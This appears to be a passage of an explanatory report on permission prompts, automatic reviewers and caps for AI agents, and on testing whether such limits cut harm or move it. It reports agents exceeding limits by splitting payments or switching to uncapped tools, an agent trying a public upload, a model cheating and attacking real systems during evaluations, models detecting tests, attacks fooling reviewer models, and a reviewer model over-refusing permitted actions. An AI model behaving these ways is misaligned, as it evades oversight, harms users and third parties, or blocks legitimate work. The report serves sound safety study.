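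Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Most approved the command even early on, so fatigue during the session explains only part of the result. Some may already have had the habit of approving prompts without checking them, or may not have recognised the danger.

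Many users also loosen the checks in their settings. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some system commands automatically. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow whole programming languages, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so the share of users with an almost unlimited rule could be about a quarter or about a half. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed.

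OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff. A sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python", and one person had given Codex standing permission to start another copy of itself with no checks (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often. New Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run on full automatic approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rises with experience. Experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's study as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They seem to move from approving each step to stepping in when something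 looks wrong. This works for a long job that someone can stop halfway, but not for a deletion that takes a second.

Some evidence suggests that code reviewers also approve out of habit. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared people's early and late reviews of code written by agents. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while reviewers put less effort into comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. If a host offers "always allow" after the tenth approval, the user may accept just because they are tired.

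### Letting users write the rules in advance

People who dislike constant prompts could instead decide once what the agent may do. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

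| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model picks the actions to ask about | 10.0 | 54% |
| The user sets "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions the assistant asked them about. Having set rules may have made them feel protected, although the experiment can't show this. Some approvals may have been reasonable, since a person might well want the lounge pass once the assistant suggests it.

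The second row suggests that fewer prompts may not make people more careful. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to users for approval, but users who saw ten prompts blocked no more of these actions than users who saw 18. A session of 18 actions may be too short for fatigue to matter much, and no real money was at stake.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox reduces the number of prompts because the agent can work freely inside it. By default, Codex can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but must ask before using the network. In OpenAI's illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. However, Anthropic points out that someone has to configure each new capability, and that anything needing network access breaks the isolation.

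Both companies now have a second model review riskier actions in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with this reviewer than with manual approval. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default on several plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

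The first two rows below come from the developers. The others come from *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested three products from outside.

| Test | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases of an overeager agent and ordinary staff use | 17% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI, invented cases of an overeager agent and requests that users had approved | 9.7% | 0.9% |
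| Claude Code, vague request | 67% | 42% |
| Claude Code, same actions with the scope stated | 8% | 2% |
| Codex, vague request | 92% | 10% |
| Codex, same actions with the scope stated | 20% to 26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code, vague request | 80% | 29% |
| Qwen Code, same actions with the scope stated | 20% | 2% |

Anthropic's 17% comes from a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For instance, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

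Yang and colleagues' figures for vague requests look alarming mainly because instructions were missing. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The agent tries to delete a colleague's files, the reviewer approves, and the researchers count the approval as a miss. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the relevant rule appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A person who saw only the request would probably have approved many of these actions too.

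Adding one sentence stating which files, owners and systems the task covered greatly reduced both kinds of reviewer mistake. When the three agents reran all 128 operations tasks with the sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The researchers wrote the sentences from the answer key, and a real user may not know the boundaries so exactly, but stating the scope is still much easier than reading 50 prompts.

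A stronger reviewing model didn't help in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 missed one of 24 bad actions, compared with ten for the default model, but only because it refused to answer whenever the check reached its second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number blocked rose from 23 to 134, and few users would leave a reviewer like that switched on.

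Anthropic also tested auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands its testers had seen, and auto mode blocked 89% of them. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that nobody had explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker, because users choose their own mode and the sample includes only flagged sessions.

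Deliberate attacks can be more successful against these reviewers. Apollo Research, a safety company, designed attacks to get past auto mode, and 7% still succeeded after Anthropic strengthened it. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer, and the company warns against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

Automatic review can also catch an agent that substitutes a larger action for one it couldn't complete. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode denied the upload and asked the user what to do. A fault rather than a limit had stopped the first upload, but a tired user might have approved the second because uploading to the internal drive had been fine.

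### When doctors and nurses override a check

Hospitals have dealt with the same problem for decades. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the system may warn of an allergy, a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Experts who later checked the records judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

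One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows why the override rate alone is a poor guide.

| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Same drug ordered twice | 29% | 82% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |

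Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney ones. Many patients with a recorded allergy had taken the drug before without a reaction. Naeem, Alwadie and colleagues (2022), in *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, describe a system in Jeddah that treated the salt water in a drip as part of the drug that had caused an allergy, so it warned about other drugs given in salt water. They calculated that refining 14 alerts and turning off four would remove about 32% of the most severe warnings. But they also cite research in which inappropriate overrides made patient harm six times as likely, so it would be a mistake to turn off alerts just because people ignore them.

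Making an override harder doesn't necessarily make it rare. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, a doctor who wanted to prescribe two drugs that should not be taken together had to contact a pharmacist for a password that changed daily. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, counted 170 separate cases in a year. Doctors cancelled 59 of the orders and went ahead with the other 111 (65.3%).

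Fatigue is unlikely to explain these overrides. The hospital had about 550 doctors, so even counting repeats there were fewer than three of these alerts per doctor a year, and phoning for a password takes deliberate effort. The researchers found no recorded harm from the 111 overrides. This is consistent with sound judgement but doesn't prove it, because a true harm rate of up to about 3% could still produce no cases among 111. Doctors gave "others" as the reason for nearly every override, so nobody could check their reasoning. Requiring a reason is of little use if people can meet the requirement with one meaningless click. The password may still have prevented some bad orders, and unlike the hard stop in the warfarin trial, it gave doctors a fairly quick way to override the alert.

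Nurses' workarounds for barcode checks were often reasonable, but some were more dangerous than an override. Before giving a drug, a nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband and the package. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) found 15 kinds of workaround at five hospitals. They identified 31 causes, including barcodes covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. Over a month at four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of medications. In about 93% of those overrides, the barcode was missing, unreadable or wouldn't scan.

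Skipping the scan was sound judgement when a patient needed a drug urgently, and could be when scanning would have woken a sleeping patient. Keeping spare copies of patients' barcodes on a cart, a doorframe or a belt ring was much riskier. Overriding the scan leaves a record that nobody confirmed the patient, whereas scanning a spare barcode creates a false record that the nurse scanned the right wristband, even if the drug went to the person in the next bed. Lending an agent an administrator's login similarly makes the records show an authorised person doing everything the agent did.

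The barcode system was still worth having. In one year at the four hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 mismatch warnings.

### Fifty prompts a day

Suppose a developer gets 50 prompts a day and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 250 working days, that makes 12,500 prompts and an average of 12.5 dangerous requests.

A careful review takes a minute and catches 90% of dangerous requests. Habitual approval takes eight seconds, about the average in Yan's experiment when people approved every action, and catches 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers. The third option is to ask only about large or irreversible actions. This example assumes that doing so produces three prompts a day, that these include 90% of dangerous requests, and that the developer reviews all three carefully. The other 47 actions run automatically in a sandbox.

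| Approach | Time per day | Dangerous requests caught | Let through per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of all 50 | 50 minutes | 90% | 1.3 |
| Habitual approval of all 50 | 7 minutes | 13.6% | 10.8 |
| Careful review of three | 3 minutes | 81% | 2.4 |
| No checks | None | 0% | 12.5 |

Carefully reviewing every prompt is safest, but it takes about 196 more hours a year than reviewing three a day and stops only about one more dangerous request. Few developers would keep it up. If the developer in this example does so for 20 days and then turns the prompts off, 11.6 dangerous requests get through that year, more than if the developer had approved prompts out of habit all year.

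The third option depends most on people reading the three prompts carefully. Only about one prompt in 67 is dangerous, so the developer could start approving out of habit again. Yan's participants blocked 54% of unrequested actions when a model chose the prompts. If the developer catches the same share of dangerous requests, 6.4 get through in a year. That is still better than habitual approval, as is any catch rate above about 15% of the dangerous requests in the group.

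The host also has to choose the right three. If only half of the dangerous requests are among them, 6.9 get through even if the user reads every prompt carefully. A prompt should describe the effect, such as "permanently deletes 40,000 files, with no backup", because users can tell very little from a script's name. If approval is slow, the developer has a reason to batch several changes into one request, which makes each prompt harder to read.

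### Who can turn the checks off

A company can also take some of these choices away from its users. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes settings that limit the company's own staff to two modes, both inside the sandbox. Codex can reach expected websites freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Claude Code's auto mode ignores any "always allow" rule broad enough to let it run any program, though the rule applies again when the user leaves that mode.

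This works best when the permitted mode is good enough for ordinary work. If it isn't, a developer may run the agent from a personal account that the company can't see, much as nurses carried spare barcodes. A company that expects legitimate exceptions would probably do better to offer a recorded override for a single task, like the one-payment approval for the 700-dollar refund.

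## Testing whether a limit has lowered harm or moved it

A limit may reduce harm or only move it to a tool the limit doesn't cover, even if the company has set the limit sensibly, worded the refusals carefully and kept users from switching it off. The most direct way to find out which has happened is to run the same tasks with and without the limit and compare how they end.

### Running the same tasks twice

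The comparison takes five steps:

1. Collect real past tasks, mostly ones that would go over the limit. Add some ordinary tasks to check that the limit doesn't interfere with them.
2. Run each task several times without the limit and several times with it, keeping the model, tools and instructions the same.
3. Follow every blocked task to its end. If the agent hands a request to a person, the task ends when that person has answered and someone has acted on the answer.
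4. For each run, record the total exposure (all the money, files or data that the agent's actions put at risk, whichever tool it used), the largest single action, and the route the agent took.
5. Record whether each action was correct and whether anyone could undo it.

Davidovich and colleagues ran their coding tasks at three policy levels in a similar way. Before each run they checked that every restriction worked, and they discarded the run if one didn't. They measured only success and cost, so an operator would also have to measure the size of the agent's actions. Moving to their strictest level changed several restrictions at once, so they couldn't attribute the effect to any one of them. It is better to change one thing at a time, as Lian and colleagues did when they kept the second tool fixed and varied only the hint and the reason for the failure.

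The operator should test the model inside the software it will run in. Without restrictions, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks in OpenAI's Codex but 34.5% in xAI's rival product, Grok Build. If the software changes a model's performance on ordinary work that much, it could easily change how the model reacts to a refusal too.

The test needs runs without the limit, even when their outcome seems obvious, because agents sometimes take a large action when nothing blocks the small one. If an agent would have cancelled a few whole orders anyway, the limit did not cause those cancellations, and only the runs without it can show how many there would have been.

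### Why counting blocked actions isn't enough

Many operators will already have a count of blocked actions, but even a high count doesn't show that the limit has lowered harm, because it leaves out what the agent does next. An agent that hits a refund cap 100 times may pay out nothing afterwards, or it may cancel 100 orders.

The count of blocked actions also depends heavily on how often the agent retries. In Davidovich and colleagues' strictest runs, network denials made up 90.5% of all blocked actions, mostly because agents kept trying. In the *LEANGUARD* experiments, a fuller refusal message cut the blocked calls of one small model, Qwen3.5-2B, by 47%, from 271 to 144, but cut the number of distinct actions behind those calls by only 26%, from 141 to 104. Counting calls therefore makes the message look almost twice as effective as counting distinct actions does.

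Blocked actions can fall while exposure stays the same or rises, if agents learn to go straight to routes the limit doesn't cover. The agent that copied a customer file into the vendor folder without first trying to move it was never denied, so its action wasn't counted.

On the 32 tasks where the strictest policy broke the standard solution but another one existed, failed runs contained 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. Davidovich and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect. An agent that is already struggling will probably hit more restrictions, and longer runs leave more time to hit them. The number of blocked actions can therefore help identify runs to read, but it isn't much use for judging the limit.

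### One hundred refunds

Suppose an agent receives 100 refund requests, each for more than 500 dollars and averaging 700 dollars. Without a cap, it pays them all. With a 500-dollar cap, it stops in 70 cases, splits the refund into smaller payments in 18, and takes an action the cap doesn't cover in 12, such as cancelling a large order.

| What the agent does | Requests | Average payment per request | Total |
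|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Splits | 18 | 700 | 12,600 |
| Takes an uncapped route | 12 | 4,000 | 48,000 |
| All requests with the cap | 100 | 606 | 60,600 |
| All requests without the cap | 100 | 700 | 70,000 |

The cap lowers exposure by 9,400 dollars, or about 13%, but makes the worst payments nearly six times as large. In any ten blocked requests, there is a 72% chance that at least one ends in an uncapped payment (1 − 0.88^10), so the typical worst loss in a group of ten rises from around 700 dollars to around 4,000. A large retailer might accept that for a lower total, but a small shop might not if it can't spare 4,000 dollars in one week.

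The total is also close to 70,000 dollars, the point above which the cap does net harm. If the agent still splits 18 requests and k others take the uncapped route, exposure is 12,600 + 4,000k dollars. That is 68,600 dollars with 14 uncapped payments and 72,600 dollars with 15.

Twelve in 100 is only what happened in this test, and the agent's true rate could be a good deal higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate a plausible range for a proportion, and it works fairly well for small counts:

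(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 7% to 20%. Exposure under the cap would be about 40,600 dollars at the bottom of that range and 92,600 at the top, so the test doesn't settle whether the cap lowers exposure.

To separate 12% from the break-even rate of 14.35%, the operator has to shrink the margin of error to 2.35 percentage points. By the usual approximation, this takes 1.96² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.0235², or roughly 730 blocked requests. But if the true rate is exactly 12%, a test of that size has only about an even chance of giving a clear answer, and the operator needs about 1,700 requests for an 80% chance. The calculation also treats every uncapped payment as 4,000 dollars. If the payments vary with a standard deviation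 of 4,000 dollars, the operator needs about 1,550 requests instead of 730 for an even chance. Ten tasks run ten times each also count as fewer than 100 requests if the agent does much the same thing every time it repeats a task.

Exposure may be the wrong thing to compare, because the table treats every dollar paid as a dollar at risk and most refund requests are probably genuine. Suppose 90 of the 100 customers are owed their money, and the ten false claims make up the same share of each of the three outcomes. Without the cap, the company loses only the 7,000 dollars paid on false claims. With the cap, it loses 1,260 dollars on the splits. It also loses 3,300 dollars on each uncapped payment to a customer who was owed 700 and 4,000 on each one to a customer who was owed nothing, an average of 3,370. The twelve uncapped payments bring the total loss to 41,700 dollars, about six times the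 loss without the cap.

On these assumptions, the cap does net harm if at least two requests in 100 take the uncapped route. The Wilson interval starts at 7%, so 100 runs are enough to show net harm, even though they were too few to answer the question about exposure. An operator who records whether each payment was owed may need a much smaller test, and may get a different answer.

### What to look for in live records

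An operator who can't run every request twice can still look in ordinary payment records for actions clustered just under the limit, a gap just above it, and more very large actions than before.

Economists have studied the first two patterns in detail, mostly in tax data. In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem measure them at Pakistan's tax cutoffs by sorting taxpayers into narrow income bands and fitting a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands near each cutoff. The curve estimates how many people would have been in each band if the cutoff didn't exist. If c is the actual number in a band and ĉ is the number on the curve, then

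B = sum of (c − ĉ) over the bands just below the cutoff

M = sum of (ĉ − c) over the bands just above it

B is the excess below the cutoff, and M is the shortfall above it. People who moved below the cutoff must have come from above it, so Kleven and Waseem widen the upper range until M equals B. Kleven (2016) reports in *Bunching* that researchers have also begun to use such methods to study regulation, education and private prices.

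In the tax results, people in a range just above each cutoff could have worked less and taken home more. About 90% of the wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed who would have been in that range without the cutoff stayed in it anyway. So a small gap above a limit may mean that most people haven't noticed the limit or can't easily adjust, and the reaction could grow as they learn.

Payments can cluster at a limit just because it is a round number. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem found that almost 60% of self-employed taxpayers reported their income in even thousands, and the tax cutoffs were also at round numbers. They corrected for this by measuring the clusters at similar round numbers with no cutoff. An operator with a 500-dollar cap can check whether payments also cluster at 400 and 600 dollars, or whether they already clustered at 500 before the cap existed.

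Moving the limit is a stronger check. When Pakistan replaced the cutoffs for wage earners in 2008, the clusters and gaps at the old cutoffs disappeared. If an operator raises a cap from 500 to 550 dollars and the cluster moves with it, the cap almost certainly caused the cluster.

The same study found evidence that some taxpayers in Pakistan rerouted income from one tax category to another. People paid higher rates if more than half of their income came from self-employment, and an unusual number reported a share just under half. An agent's operator should likewise check whether payments have moved between tools, because a list of payment sizes for one tool can't show this.

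### Where the tax method fails for agents

Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* sets out three assumptions behind the method, all of which agents can break: incomes would be smoothly distributed without the cutoff, the people who cluster below it come from a continuous range just above, and the share who fail to react is roughly constant near the cutoff.

The table below shows why, using the 100 refunds from before and another 900 that were under the cap. Of the 18 split refunds, ten have two roughly equal payments, and eight have one payment of 500 dollars and another for the rest.

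| Size of payment | Month before the cap | Month with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 400 dollars | 850 | 878 |
| 401 to 500 dollars | 50 | 58 |
| 501 to 1,000 dollars | 100 | 0 |
| More than 1,000 dollars | 0 | 12 |

Payments barely cluster under the cap, and eight extra payments in a band that normally has 50 could easily be chance. Most of the split payments are well below 500 dollars, and each split request becomes two payments, so the excess below the cap needn't equal the shortfall above it. Grouping the payments by order would reveal all 18 splits.

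There are no payments in that range because the host refused them all, so the gap shows only that the host enforces the cap. To see how agents react to the cap, the operator needs a record of what they requested, including refused requests, as well as what they paid.

The 12 large payments are the most important line in the table, but the tax method is likely to miss them. Kleven and Waseem fit their curve to incomes far from the cutoff because they expect the cutoff not to affect those incomes. If some 700-dollar refunds have turned into 4,000-dollar cancellations, the curve is fitted to data that includes those cancellations, so they look normal. Kleven and Waseem discuss a similar problem, in which a tax cutoff makes some people stop working or leave the tax records. They argue that this is rare near the cutoff, because somebody who earns slightly too much can get below it by earning slightly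 less. An agent may not choose the nearest option, and might cancel an order to get around a refused 510-dollar refund as readily as a refused 900-dollar one.

Agents' requests aren't smoothly distributed either, because many shops price goods at 499 or 599 dollars. The share that doesn't react can also change overnight if someone rewords the refusal. Kleven and Waseem had about a million tax returns a year, whereas most operators have a few thousand payments, too few to fit a reliable curve. It is usually better to compare payment sizes before and after the limit, across every tool, and read the records of the largest payments one by one. That comparison can still mislead if the season, the prices or the model changed in the same month.

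### When the test itself is misleading

A test with simulated tools can only find routes around a limit that use those tools. If the test version of a support agent has a refund tool but no cancellation tool, the test will miss any cancellations the live agent might make, and the refund cap will look better than it is. The test should include every tool the live agent has, with the same names, permissions and error messages. Simulation can also exaggerate a danger, because a real bank might stop a suspicious transfer that a simulated one lets through.

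Tasks that are impossible under the limit also distort the results. Seven of Davidovich and colleagues' 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest policy. With those tasks excluded, the drop in success rate shrinks from between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points to between 2.4 and 13.5. The automatic grading was also too strict on five tasks, where it required a detail that the policy blocked but the task didn't need, such as installing a tool in one exact place. On one of these tasks, agents had put the tool in their own workspace, and correcting the check raised their success rate from zero to 80.6%.

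Impossible tasks can also bring out behaviour that is otherwise rare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made unsolvable. AISI says the model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own test systems. Operators should keep such runs, because limits make some real tasks impossible too, but the results should be reported separately. If a third of the test tasks are impossible and only one in fifty real ones is, the combined average will make agents look far more reckless than they are in real use.

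Rare large losses are the hardest to test for. In the earlier file-deletion example, the break-even rate was one volume reset in about 330 blocked deletions, or 0.3%. If an operator watches 100 blocked deletions and sees no reset, the true rate could still be about 3%, ten times the break-even rate. It takes about 1,000 blocked deletions with no resets to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%, and about 10,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.03%. Few operators will test each limit this much. It is easier to list the largest action still open to the agent, assume it will happen one day, and decide whether the company could recover. If it couldn't, the operator should block that action without waiting to see it happen in a test.

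### Agents that suspect a test

Models can often tell when they are being tested, and this may be getting harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically read the text in which an agent plans its actions, and a suspicion of being tested would also appear there.

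*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that suspects it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. It may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences. A refund agent with a cap might stop if it suspects a test, or it might cancel the order because it believes no real customer or company is involved.

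*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, gives some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test. In runs on hazardous tasks where the reasoning was visible, models appeared to suspect a test 19% of the time when asked for a single answer, but only 6% of the time when they acted and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. If the same ratio applied to the refund agent, and it suspected a test throughout the trial but never in service, an uncapped rate of 12% in the trial would mean about 19.5% in service, well above the break-even rate of 14.35%.

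That figure is weak evidence here because the robot tasks are very different from refunds, and the runs that prompted suspicion may have been more obviously dangerous, which could itself have made the model more careful. *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes overall. In one run, the model suspected it was in a simulation where refusing might be correct, then decided that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that mentioned a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model seemed to recognise the test.

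A model can also be wrong about what is simulated. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real, uninvolved people through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. So an operator testing a limit shouldn't dismiss a cancelled order because the agent wrote that the shop looked fake.

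Comparing runs with and without the limit removes some of this bias if agents are equally likely to suspect a test in both. But a refusal in the middle of an ordinary task could make an agent suspect a test, and the limit would then look safer in the trial than it is in real use.

The best remedy is to run part of the comparison on live work, where the agent has no simulation to detect. The company could randomly give half of its customer accounts a 500-dollar cap and the other half a 1,000-dollar cap, with the same daily ceiling on all money leaving through any tool. The ceiling limits how much the company can lose in the experiment. Assigning whole accounts is better than assigning single requests, because a customer whose refund fails in the morning may ask again in the afternoon and get the other cap. This doesn't measure how the agent behaves without any limits, but most operators are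 choosing between two limits.

### Keeping, changing or removing the limit

The operator should write down the rules for a decision before seeing any results. Otherwise it is easy to choose whichever of total exposure, actual losses and the largest action makes the limit look best. The following rules would suit most limits on money or files:

- Keep the limit if losses are lower with it across the whole plausible range, and the company could survive the largest action still open to the agent.
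- If most of the harm comes through one uncovered route, extend the limit to that route before considering anything else. In the refund example, exposure falls from 60,600 dollars to 12,600 if the 12 uncapped requests then stop, or to 21,000 if the agent splits them instead. The operator has to test again afterwards, because the agent may find a third route.
- If the agent mostly splits, replace the limit on each action with a limit on the running total, or add one.
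- If most of the blocked requests were proper, raise the limit or make approval faster. A lower limit would block more proper requests and give the agent more occasions to look for another route.
- If the result is unclear, look at the largest open action. When the company could absorb it, it can keep the limit and collect more cases. When it couldn't, it should close that route or require a person's approval for it now.
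- Remove the limit if losses are clearly higher with it and nobody can close the route that causes them. The operator should do this for a small share of accounts first, keep a ceiling on the total, and give the agent a safer way to do the same work, such as a holding folder for deleted files.

Even after a limit passes, the company should repeat the comparison whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or rewords the refusal. A short version, using only the 20 or 30 past tasks that led to the largest actions, is quick enough to run before each of these changes goes live. It has too few tasks to measure a rate, but it can show that a route the company thought it had blocked is open again.
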